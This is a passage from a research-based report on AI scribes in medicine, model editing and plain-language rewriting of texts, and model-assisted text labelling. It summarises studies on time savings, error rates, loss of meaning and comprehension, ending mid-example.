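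Self-reports are more favourable, especially about evening work. Berg (2025), in *With ambient AI, 93% of doctors can give patients "full attention"*, describes a pilot at Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, where clinicians reported less after-hours work on notes. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians without a control group, also found a significant drop after 30 days. Neither the Wisconsin logs, with extreme values removed, nor Rotenstein and colleagues' main analysis shows a clear drop. The studies cover different clinics, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but clinicians who find evening work less tiring may well remember it as shorter.

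A study that covers a large number of notes can still have this problem. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, a study of a European clinic chain, bases its main finding about time on what staff remembered.

### Why good drafts save little time

An AI scribe can't save more time on a note than the physician used to spend writing it. Suppose a physician spends 4 minutes 30 seconds on a note. Reading a 400-word draft takes about 1 minute 40 seconds and correcting it takes another minute, so the scribe saves 1 minute 50 seconds. If the physician uses it in a third of visits, the average saving across all notes is 37 seconds per note.

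Clinicians also already save some writing by using templates, which fill in standard wording. In Wisconsin, 56 of the 66 already used them. Longer drafts also take longer to read. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports on a study in which notes grew longer while documentation time fell modestly.

Rotenstein and colleagues found that total time in the records system fell by 13 minutes, less than the 16 saved on documentation. They suggest that clinicians spent some of the difference checking notes, answering patients' messages or reading test results, but they did not measure this. Clinicians with a scribe also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Only about a third of those clinicians used the scribe in at least half of their visits, and that group saved 27 minutes per eight hours.

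### What clinicians gain besides time

The drop in burnout looks too large for the small amount of time saved. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, told RheumNow that the reductions in time "are unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Clinicians attribute the drop to no longer having to listen, remember and type at once. Ten clinicians interviewed after the Wisconsin trial described less stress and more attention to the patient. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the software.

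Direct observation supports part of this. In Singapore, clinicians looked at the patient for 77% of the consultation with the scribe and 70% without it. Of the 39 patients there who answered a survey, 27 agreed that their doctor had focused on them more.

The findings on burnout are less certain than those on eye contact, because clinicians knew whether they had a scribe and many were keen to have one. Early surveys found the largest drops in burnout. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51% to 29% in six weeks at Mass General Brigham, one of the health systems in Rotenstein and colleagues' study. The randomised trials had comparison groups and still found improvement, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

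Employers may save money even where clinicians save little time. After its trial, the Wisconsin system cut the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35 and reduced its costs by $4.4 million.

### Errors in the drafts

In a survey at UCLA, physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns, and reported one mild safety event. The survey includes only errors that physicians noticed.

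In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. Models searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors, and two further model reviewers tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this review in 31% of the notes. Typical errors involved allergies and medication, and two scribes described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls. Some notes gave the patient an invented identity, which may be rarer in practice because many clinics connect the scribe to the patient's record. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 25%. Two clinicians checked samples blind and upheld 32 of 33 errors.

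The error rate depends heavily on the standard for counting errors. A reviewing model confirmed 9% of the suspected errors when given a strict instruction and 79% of the same set when given a lenient one. Across standards, the share of sampled notes counted as having an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Rates from different studies therefore can't be used to rank products.

Human notes contain errors too, so it is more useful to compare AI and human notes on the same consultations. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 30 blinded raters compared notes by eleven AI scribes and 18 people on five standard cases. The human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality. Like the discharge summaries, the AI notes were unedited drafts, which a clinician is supposed to correct before signing.

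### How carefully clinicians review

Clinicians edit AI drafts before signing them. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with signed notes from 34,726 visits at the University of California, Irvine, between December 2023 and April 2025. Everyday medical terms fell by 28% and clinical terms by 29%, so clinicians mostly cut text. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, 175 edited moderately, 28 edited heavily and four changed almost nothing.

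*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced wording, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. This suggests that some drafts were worded too confidently, the same fault that Peters and Chin-Yee found in summaries of research.

Edits don't reliably show whether a doctor checked a draft, though, because a doctor can shorten it without comparing it with the conversation, and one who checks every line may find nothing to change. Few will replay a recording after each visit, so they probably rely on memory, which is least reliable for noticing what the draft left out. A better test would be to plant errors in drafts and count how many of them clinicians correct before signing.

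*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested whether physicians' edits improved notes written by a diagnostic system or by human clinicians. The physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of cases, and they consistently corrected invented statements. But independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after the edits.

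## Editing and redrafting text at work

People in the hospital studies corrected text that a model had written, whereas office workers often ask a model to improve an email, notice or report they have written themselves. The more freedom they give the model to choose words, the greater the risk that it changes the meaning.

- Correcting means fixing spelling, grammar and punctuation. Most of the text should stay as it was.
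- Shortening means cutting words. The model has to decide what is unimportant, and a condition such as "if the supplier agrees" can look like padding.
- Changing the tone affects wording throughout, including words such as "probably" and "should" that show how sure the writer is.
- Redrafting from notes means writing new sentences. A note such as "delay, supplier, new date?" leaves out who caused what, so the model has to guess.

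A model asked to "improve" a text may correct it, cut it and change its tone all at once, so it is safer to ask for the specific change the text needs.

### An editing procedure

1. List what must not change, such as names, figures, dates, conditions, promises and expressions of doubt, and put the list in the instruction.
2. State the kind of edit and its limits, for example "correct the grammar only" or "cut to 80 words but keep every condition".
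3. Ask for a marked comparison that shows each deletion and addition. The compare function of a word processor is more reliable than a model's own list of its changes, which may be incomplete.
4. Read the changes as well as the new version. A fluent sentence gives no hint of a word that is missing from it.
5. Restore lost qualifications, and compare again after every further round of editing.

Suppose the manager of an apartment building drafts this notice:

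> We're sorry about the lift. The engineer thinks the fault is probably in the door motor. If the new part arrives by Thursday, the lift should be running again by Friday evening, but it won't stop at floors 5 and 6 until we've inspected the doors there.

The manager asks a model to make it sound more professional, and gets this:

> We apologise for the disruption. Our engineer has traced the fault to the door motor, and the lift will be back in service by Friday evening. It will not stop at floors 5 and 6 until we have inspected the doors there.

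A comparison shows these changes:

| Draft | Edited version | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| We're sorry about the lift | We apologise for the disruption | None that matters |
| thinks the fault is probably in | has traced the fault to | A guess becomes a diagnosis |
| If the new part arrives by Thursday | (deleted) | The condition is gone |
| should be running again | will be back in service | An estimate becomes a promise |
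| won't, we've | will not, we have | None |

The edited notice reads well, and its day and floor numbers are right. But a tenant who uses a wheelchair might now plan to come home on Friday because of a promise the manager never made. The corrected middle part could read: "Our engineer believes the door motor is probably at fault. If the new part arrives by Thursday, we expect the lift to be back in service by Friday evening."

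When a model has changed nearly every word, a marked comparison is hard to read, and it is quicker to put the two versions side by side and look for each item on the list from step 1.

### Changes of meaning in practice

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested how models edit 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their own draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay.

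The models changed the texts most when asked to complete or expand them, but they also made large changes when asked for minimal edits, cutting the use of pronouns by 31% to 56%. The students' own revisions typically changed the use of any word class by less than 5%.

One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to edit only the grammar, reversed the comparison by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. All three models are small and cheap, so a stronger model may make fewer such errors.

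Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but it is unclear how often this happens. Their evidence consists of examples and a measure based on embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. By this measure, the models changed the essays more than the students did, and changed them all in much the same way.

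Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, used the same embedding program to compare 300 personal stories with rewrites made by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026. The average similarity between original and rewrite was 0.84 to 0.90, against 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen reached the more reassuring conclusion that the models had mainly changed the style.

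Neither result shows how often redrafting changes a text's meaning. Embeddings reflect topic and wording, so the lift notice would score as very similar to its draft even though the redraft turned an estimate into a promise. A better test would have people compare the versions sentence by sentence and count the claims that differ.

Van Nuenen's rewrites also contained fewer words such as "because" and "therefore", even when the instruction was to preserve the author's voice. If the reasons in a text matter, they belong on the list of things that must not change.

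### Noy and Zhang's experiment

The best-known figures on time and quality come from an experiment that Noy and Zhang ran in January and February 2023 and reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 college-educated professionals, including managers, marketers, grant writers and consultants, two writing tasks from their own occupations. The tasks included press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails. A random half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

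Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, from 27 minutes to 16, and raised the average grade by 18%. Participants with low grades on the first task became faster and better, while those with high grades worked faster at the same quality. A fifth of the people with access didn't use ChatGPT, and 10% to 20% of the comparison group did, so the effect of using it was probably larger than these averages.

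These were drafting tasks in which participants started from a written assignment. Most of those who used ChatGPT submitted its text with few or no changes. Those who said they had edited it were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. Their editing did not raise their grades, and graders gave ChatGPT's raw output equally good marks.

People's own estimates of their editing time were much higher. In Noy and Zhang's March 2023 working paper, which covers 444 of the participants, the ChatGPT group reported spending more than half of their time editing, which would be about nine minutes. They may have included time spent reading the output and writing prompts.

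Only a small side test involved rewriting. After the second task, 30% of the ChatGPT group could revise or replace the text they had written unaided for the first task. Of these, 17% used ChatGPT to edit their text and 19% replaced it with ChatGPT's output. The test measured how many people wanted help with a finished text, but not whether editing improved it. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence about editing, even though more than half of the writing requests in the consumer ChatGPT data start from an existing text.

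Noy and Zhang warned against applying the figures to real jobs, where they expected somewhat smaller gains. Their tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well because a short prompt could describe each one and none required precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy told MIT News, in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, that the benefit would be smaller at work "because you need to spend time fact-checking and writing the prompts".

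Two months later, 42% of the ChatGPT group and 27% of the comparison group had used ChatGPT at work in the past week. In an earlier follow-up, about a third of the non-users said it was not useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. Current assistants can read company files, which partly solves this problem, but someone still has to check the result.

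### Education and performance without the model

Noy and Zhang's participants all had a college education. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of people, with 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished high school and completed less than half of a further degree, if any, while the more educated group had completed more than half of one.

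Between September and November 2025, each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem in a business such as a cafeteria. They had to study a report with text, a table and a chart, then write a reply that explained the cause and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen half had a GPT-4.1-based assistant that already had the report.

| Effect of access to the assistant | Less educated | More educated |
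|---|---|---|
| Score on the email | +1.24 standard deviations | +0.83 |
| Time on the task | −1.0 minute of 10.7 | −1.5 minutes of 10.4 |
| Score on the follow-up without the assistant | +0.17 | +0.07 (could be chance) |

Without the assistant, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With it, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large, and could be due to chance. Less educated people with the assistant also did better than more educated people without it. GPT-5 mini graded the emails, which could favour text by a similar model, but two economics students graded a tenth of them by hand and their scores closely matched the model's.

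Like Noy and Zhang's main tasks, this was a drafting task, and it also required a good deal of analysis. About 67% of people who used the assistant asked it to write the reply, and only a few asked it to edit or extend their own draft. In 64% of cases, the final email contained a complete copy of text from the assistant. The result therefore doesn't show that editing help would narrow the gap as much, since an editor can't supply a diagnosis the writer has missed.

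Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without the assistant. People who had used it did no worse than the comparison group, which suggests that they had not simply sent good emails without understanding them. The less educated group did slightly better, though among people who had had access, the more educated still scored 0.20 standard deviations higher.

Among people who had asked for help with a large part of the task, slow and fast workers wrote equally good emails, but the slow ones scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher in the follow-up. People chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more interested. The follow-up questions came straight after the task and concerned the same problem, so they can't show whether people write better or worse after months of using a model.

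### Customer support and job applications

A higher grade for a text matters in practice only if the text gets a better result. In customer support, a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), cited by Cruces and colleagues, found that 5,172 agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant. Novice and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the most experienced gained little. Resolving an issue takes more than a well-written reply, so these figures do not isolate the effect on writing.

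Better writing can fail to help job applicants. *Labor market signals* (2026) found in two field experiments that models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvement was mostly in the standard parts of the letter, which influence recruiters less. When recruiters learned that applicants had used models, they valued good letters written by humans more highly.

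In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied short written proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire workers for single tasks. Galdin explained in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that an employer there receives about 60 applications within minutes and can hardly tell who is good. Tailored proposals helped employers judge ability because they took effort, which able workers found more worthwhile than others did. Economists call this kind of evidence a signal, and it loses its value once a model writes tailored text for everyone.

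To test this, Galdin and Silbert had a model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they fitted the job advertisement. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting their bid by about $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers with higher scores had usually spent longer on their proposals, and if hired they were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

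In April 2023 the platform introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. In data from after March 2024, a score one standard deviation higher was worth only about $15 and no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well.

The paper's abstract slightly overstates the result in suggesting that employers no longer paid for tailored applications, since $15 is still more than half of the earlier value. The same caution applies to its most striking numbers, which come from a simulation that assumes proposals carry no information at all. That was not yet true in the data. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Galdin and Silbert also note that Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), who studied a similar market,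 found evidence against the signalling explanation.

Many applicants on Freelancer.com live outside English-speaking countries, so the data are also relevant to people who write in a second language. Before ChatGPT, employers there were willing to pay more for tailored applications, but not detectably more for a group of general qualities that included clear, mostly correct English and a professional tone. Correcting the language alone would therefore probably not have won applicants many more jobs there, though it might where the job itself is writing.

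People who write in a second language also find it harder to check a model's edits, because they may not notice the difference between "should" and "will". They can ask the model to explain each change in their first language. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in which AI writing help drew people from different cultures towards Western styles, so the edited text may also sound less like the writer.

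### Do edited texts become alike?

About a dozen managers, recruiters and legal experts told LeadDev, a publication for software managers, that language models had made cover letters so alike that they were nearly worthless.

Several experiments reviewed in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) support at least part of the complaint. Padmakumar and He found that different people wrote more similar essays when they used a model. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. An analysis of 880,000 texts found that the core content stayed the same while the style became more uniform.

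Van Nuenen measured how a writer's style changes when a model edits a finished text. He asked three models to improve stories and tracked 13 features, such as word length, commas and the use of "I". All three models shifted each feature in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% ("I'm absolutely broken" became "I am absolutely broken"), commas rose by 67%, and the share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

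Van Nuenen tested how much of each writer's style remained by having a program match every rewrite to its original among the 300 stories, using style alone. The program correctly matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes a related measure for messages, the percentage-point drop in how often a program can identify the author after an assistant has rewritten them.

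The texts changed a lot in the same direction, but they did not become nearly identical. Claude's rewrites were only 9% closer to their common average than the originals were. Van Nuenen also did not compare the rewrites with the work of human editors, and an editor with a house style would write out contractions and replace repeated words too.

Galdin and Silbert found that scores for how well job proposals fitted the job varied more after ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of 4.6 instead of 3.0. Part of the increase may come from mixing AI-written proposals with others. The finding shows that employers could still tell proposals apart by how well they fitted the job, but it doesn't refute the managers who find them monotonous, because proposals with very different scores can still share the same phrases and tone.

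Writers can limit how much a model changes their style. When van Nuenen asked the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone, the average change was 32% smaller. The choice of model mattered more. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less when asked only to improve them than Claude or Gemini did when asked to preserve the voice.

Asking the model for advice instead of text may work better still. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Those who used it little, mostly for information or advice, wrote essays much like those of people without access. Heavy users' essays were similar to one another and took a neutral position 69% more often than those of people without access. Heavy users felt that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them. Participants chose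 how much to use the model, so some heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

People can also edit a model's draft to sound more like themselves. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) found that they did so in many ways, some by changing the model's sentences and others by adding their own text. They also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents, for example by changing "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call".

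Whether keeping a writer's personal voice is worth the effort depends on the text. A notice about a lift doesn't need one, and customers may prefer a company's replies to sound alike. Sameness does more harm when readers use the writing to tell people apart, as in applications and references, or when an employer asks staff for their opinions and the answers are all polished and neutral.

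## Rewriting specialist text in plain language

Plain-language rewriting, unlike polishing, is for new readers, such as a patient with a discharge letter that a hospital doctor wrote for the family doctor, or a tenant with a lawyer's lease. The rewrite works if these readers can explain what the text means and what they have to do. Even if every sentence is faithful to the original, it fails if the patient can't work out when to take the tablets.

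The most direct test of a plain-language rewrite is to randomly assign people to read either the original or the rewrite, then ask both groups questions about the content. This takes time and money, so researchers often instead calculate a readability score or ask readers how easy they found the text.

### Readability formulas

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

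Grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Nothing in the formula depends on what the words mean. Take these two instructions to a patient:

> Discontinue the anticoagulant two days before the operation unless your cardiologist advises otherwise.

> Stop taking your blood thinner two days before the operation.

The first sentence has a grade of about 20, the second about 7. But the second is wrong for a patient whose cardiologist wants them to keep taking the drug, and stopping it could cause a stroke. Adding "unless your heart doctor has told you something else" corrects the sentence but raises its grade to about 9, so the wrong version scores better. Changing "two days" to "ten days" would not affect the grade.

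Readability formulas are also poor at predicting which texts people find easy. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight of them with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid, the most popular formula in research on plain-language summaries, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Six of the eight formulas had correlations below 0.3. Five language models did better as judges, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.56.

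Human raters gave one of the summaries, about a breath test for lung damage, 4.05 out of 5, yet most readability formulas placed it at college level or above. The summary used the long term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explained it as "a very serious lung disease", which helps readers but doesn't improve the formulas' scores.

### The Google study

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested the comprehension of 4,563 participants directly. The Google researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash to simplify 31 short texts from medical papers, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computing, instructing it not to lose or add information. Each participant read texts from one subject in which they had no background, then answered two multiple-choice questions per text.

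Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the original texts. The gain was about the same when people could not look back at the text. Readers of the simplified texts also rated the task 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale.

Most of the benefit came from the medical papers, where correct answers rose by 14.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 20.6). The gain was 5.5 points for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for legal texts such as leases and contracts. The paper reports these smaller gains as significant, but at least the legal result looks doubtful. About as many people read the legal texts as the medical ones, so the legal estimate probably has a similar margin of error, about six points either way, which is larger than the gain.

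The average of 3.9 points also implies no gain in biology and literature combined. Yet readers of the simplified texts in those subjects were more confident in their answers, so people who find a text easier may feel surer of it without understanding it better.

More than half of the answers were wrong even with the simplified texts. The participants were paid survey-takers with little reason to read carefully, and Guidroz and colleagues expect that this lowered the scores in every group. Someone who has just received a diagnosis would probably try harder, but the study can't show whether simplification would help that person more or less than it helped the participants.

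The question with the largest gain, 38 points, was about a disease that combines scarring of the lungs with emphysema. The model rewrote "Gas exchange is impaired" as "the lungs cannot exchange gases properly", which answers the question in ordinary words. But it also changed "increasingly recognized" to "becoming more common", which is an error because doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it. A comprehension question about the lungs would not reveal this error. It occurred even though the researchers had refined the model's instructions over 824 rounds, partly to prevent such changes.

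### Discharge letters

Tests with hospital letters found larger gains. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) compared an invented Italian letter with a version GPT-4 rewrote in 2023. Participants received one version or the other depending on whether their age was an odd or even number. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 with the rewritten letter and 2 with the original. Among those without a healthcare background, the medians were 3.5 and 1. Medical and nursing students, who read a longer letter, also did better with the rewrite.

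The Gulpease index, a readability formula for Italian, gave the two versions in the online test almost the same score (48.6 for the rewrite and 49.9 for the original; higher is easier). A researcher who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the rewriting had achieved nothing. However, the rewrite did not help readers find the date of the follow-up appointment, and each group read only one invented letter, so the results may not apply to hospital letters in general.

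*Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understood three German discharge letters and GPT-4's versions of them. Four physicians first listed 24 facts per letter that a patient needs to stay safe, such as medication changes and warning symptoms. Then 48 people trained to play patients read both the original letter and GPT-4's version, in random order, and answered open questions in their own words. They fully stated 45.7% of the facts with GPT-4's version and 38.5% with the original.

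The improvement was greatest for medication, from 50.8% to 66.9%, and small for advice on preventing complications, where readers must connect a symptom with the right response. Plainer words make a dose easier to find but may not be enough to teach someone that trembling can be a sign of low blood sugar.

GPT-4 also omitted 5 of the 72 safety facts. The researchers excluded these facts from the main comparison for both versions, which favours the rewritten letters, but the overall pattern was the same when they included them. A missing fact could still matter to an individual patient.

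These readers were healthier and often better educated than many hospital patients. People who struggle with medical text may benefit more. Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 553 adults on discharge summaries in *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*. Comprehension improved especially among those with limited health literacy, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*.

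### Scan reports and consent forms

The evidence on radiology reports consists largely of ratings. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies, most of which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Patients and other laypeople rated their understanding at 4.04 out of 5 for simplified reports and 2.16 for the originals. About 7% of the simplified reports contained an error, and about 1% contained a clinically significant one, though the second figure comes from only two studies. The review notes that people's belief that they understand a report doesn't reliably show that they do.

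A randomised trial that did ask participants questions found a much smaller effect. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, showed 803 online participants a brain scan report, either in its original form or as simplified by a model given the prompt "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" Readers of the simplified report scored 5.78 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.61 for readers of the original. More than 80% of participants had a university degree and scores for the original were already high, so there was little room for improvement. The simplified report did not change anxiety, but participants were not reading about their own scans.

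The evidence for consent forms is thinner. The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 summarised consent forms for cancer trials. More than 80% of participants said they understood the trial better afterwards, but the review also notes that errors occurred when the model went beyond the source text. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 334 people to a long, medium or short form and tested their comprehension. The same design would suit forms rewritten by a model.

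### Models and human plain-language writers

In the experiments so far, readers compared a model's version with a text written for specialists. A hospital or journal that already employs someone to write for laypeople needs a comparison between the model's version and that writer's.

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, had a model write six plain-language summaries for each of 50 scientific abstracts that already had a human-written one. The model's summaries scored as easier to read on all three readability formulas, and the 150 participants generally rated them about as highly as the human ones. Yet participants answered more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. The summaries the model wrote when asked specifically for simplicity got the lowest ratings for simplicity. Many of the answers came from people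 who failed an attention check or worked unusually fast or slowly, but careless answers would normally hide a difference between the summaries rather than create one.

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, got the opposite result with a newer model and a more elaborate method. Fifty laypeople first read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on those questions. Their average comprehension score was 9.83 with these personal summaries and 9.03 with the expert-written ones. Discussing the topic with the chatbot beforehand may have helped as much as the summaries did. Everyone also read the expert summaries first, so practice could explain part of the gain.

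Participants' ratings of the summaries had practically no correlation with their comprehension. In Guo and colleagues' data, the two were only weakly related. Asking readers whether a text was clear is therefore no substitute for testing their comprehension with questions that have right and wrong answers.

Personalising summaries may have made them less accurate. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 wrote summaries with or without a profile of the reader. The share of its added explanations that a model could confirm from five short extracts of medical abstracts fell from 64% without a profile to 51% with one. Unconfirmed explanations may still be true, but an expert has more to check when a model adds more explanations of its own.

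### What an entailment score misses

Checking every sentence by hand is slow, so researchers often use a program to estimate whether the source text supports a summary. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tried this on summaries of 200 completed clinical trials, mostly of cancer treatments. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every trial for three audiences: healthcare providers, patients, and the insurers and other payers who decide what to cover. That produced 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words.

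A small language model then compared each sentence with the trial's record. It estimated the probability that the record entails the sentence, meaning the sentence must be true if the record is. It also estimated the probability that the record contradicts it. A summary's entailment score is the average entailment probability of its sentences, so three sentences with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.4.

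The average scores, which are not shares of correct sentences, were 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude and 0.25 for Gemini. One person rated 51 of the summaries on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 2.29 for factual accuracy, and the lowest average, 1.55, was for claims that went beyond the record.

The entailment score did not help find those claims. Its correlation with the human scores for unsupported claims was practically zero (−0.06), although with 51 summaries and one annotator a weak relationship remains possible. Williams explains that an unsupported claim can be medically plausible and contradict nothing in the record. For example, a summary may describe how a drug works when the record never mentions it.

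Such a sentence should still score low, because entailment requires support and not just the absence of a contradiction. The small model apparently applied that distinction badly to long technical records, and the low averages suggest that it also rejected many sentences that the record did support. When Williams gave the three models related research abstracts, the average score rose by 0.0125, which is statistically significant but too small to matter much to a reader.

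A better checking model could fix some of this, but the score ignores omissions, so a summary that leaves out a drug's most serious side effect could still get a perfect score. The score also doesn't measure whether a patient understands the summary.

### A procedure with a list of facts

The following steps check accuracy and comprehension separately.

1. Define the reader and what they need to do. "A tenant who wants to know when they can move out" is more useful to the model than "the general public".
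2. As for any edit, list the facts that must not change, here including doses and exceptions. Have someone who knows the subject make the list from the source text, before anyone has seen the rewrite.
3. Give the model the source text, the description of the reader and the list. Ask it to explain necessary technical terms instead of replacing them.
4. Have the expert look for each fact on the list in the rewrite, then look for anything the source text doesn't support. The list will serve again if someone translates the text.
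5. Ask a few people like the intended reader to use the text to solve a problem, and revise whatever misleads them.

The third step matters because a simpler word is often vaguer. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other scientific fields preferred a model's version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But replacing terms such as "NP-hard" (a class of difficult computing problems) with general phrases made the text less precise, and the researchers had experts edit the results. Statements of uncertainty need the same care. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* lists poorly conveyed diagnostic uncertainty among the risks of simplified reports, and models similarly tend to overstate research findings in summaries.

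Suppose a landlord wants a plain version of this clause:

> The tenant may terminate this agreement by not less than two months' written notice expiring on the last day of a calendar month, save that the tenant may not serve notice during the first six months.

A model might return: "After the first six months, you can leave at any time if you give two months' notice." This preserves only one of the four facts on the expert's list, the two months' notice. It omits the requirement that notice be in writing, "at any time" contradicts the end-of-month rule, and a tenant could think that notice given in month five is valid.

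A corrected version could read: "You can't give notice in the first six months. After that, you can end the lease by writing to us at least two months ahead. The lease must end on the last day of a month."

The landlord could test the corrected version by asking a few tenants who have read it: "Your lease began on 1 January and you write to us on 10 July. When does it end?" The correct answer is 30 September. Anyone who relied on the model's first version would say 10 September and might be surprised by a demand for another 20 days' rent. If tenants still say 10 September, the corrected version needs an example with dates.

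## Sorting and labelling text: accuracy against human coders

People and models can label texts from the same codebook, but a model needs more detailed rules, because only human coders can ask a colleague what a category is meant to include. Most of the human work therefore comes before the model labels the bulk of the texts.

### A labelling procedure

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, recommend most of the following steps.

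1. Write the codebook. Give each label a definition, rules for what counts and what doesn't, and an example or two. Add a label for texts that don't contain the answer.
2. Have two people label a small random sample, say 100 texts, without discussing it.
3. Compare their labels, find the rule behind each disagreement and repair it.
4. Run several models on further texts with the repaired codebook. Read the texts on which the models disagree, because these are the most likely to expose another unclear rule. Continue until clearer wording stops helping.
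5. Have the two people label a fresh random sample that played no part in the repairs. Measure how often each model agrees with each person, and how often the two people agree with each other. Drop any model that does much worse than the people.
6. Label the whole collection. Keep the codebook, the prompt, the exact model version and the date.

The rules for what counts as each label deserve more effort than the rest of the prompt. In a test with seven open models, explicit rules raised agreement with human coders by about 3 percentage points. Giving the model a role added about 1 point, and asking it to reason step by step added less than 1.

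Running one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for running several. Over ten runs, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that people disagreed about and 11% of the others, so its changes helped identify those texts. But Gemma 3 27B changed its label on only 2% and 1%, respectively.

### One comment under two rules

Suppose the city council's codebook for the bus plan says: "Label a comment 'delay' if it complains about delays." A resident writes:

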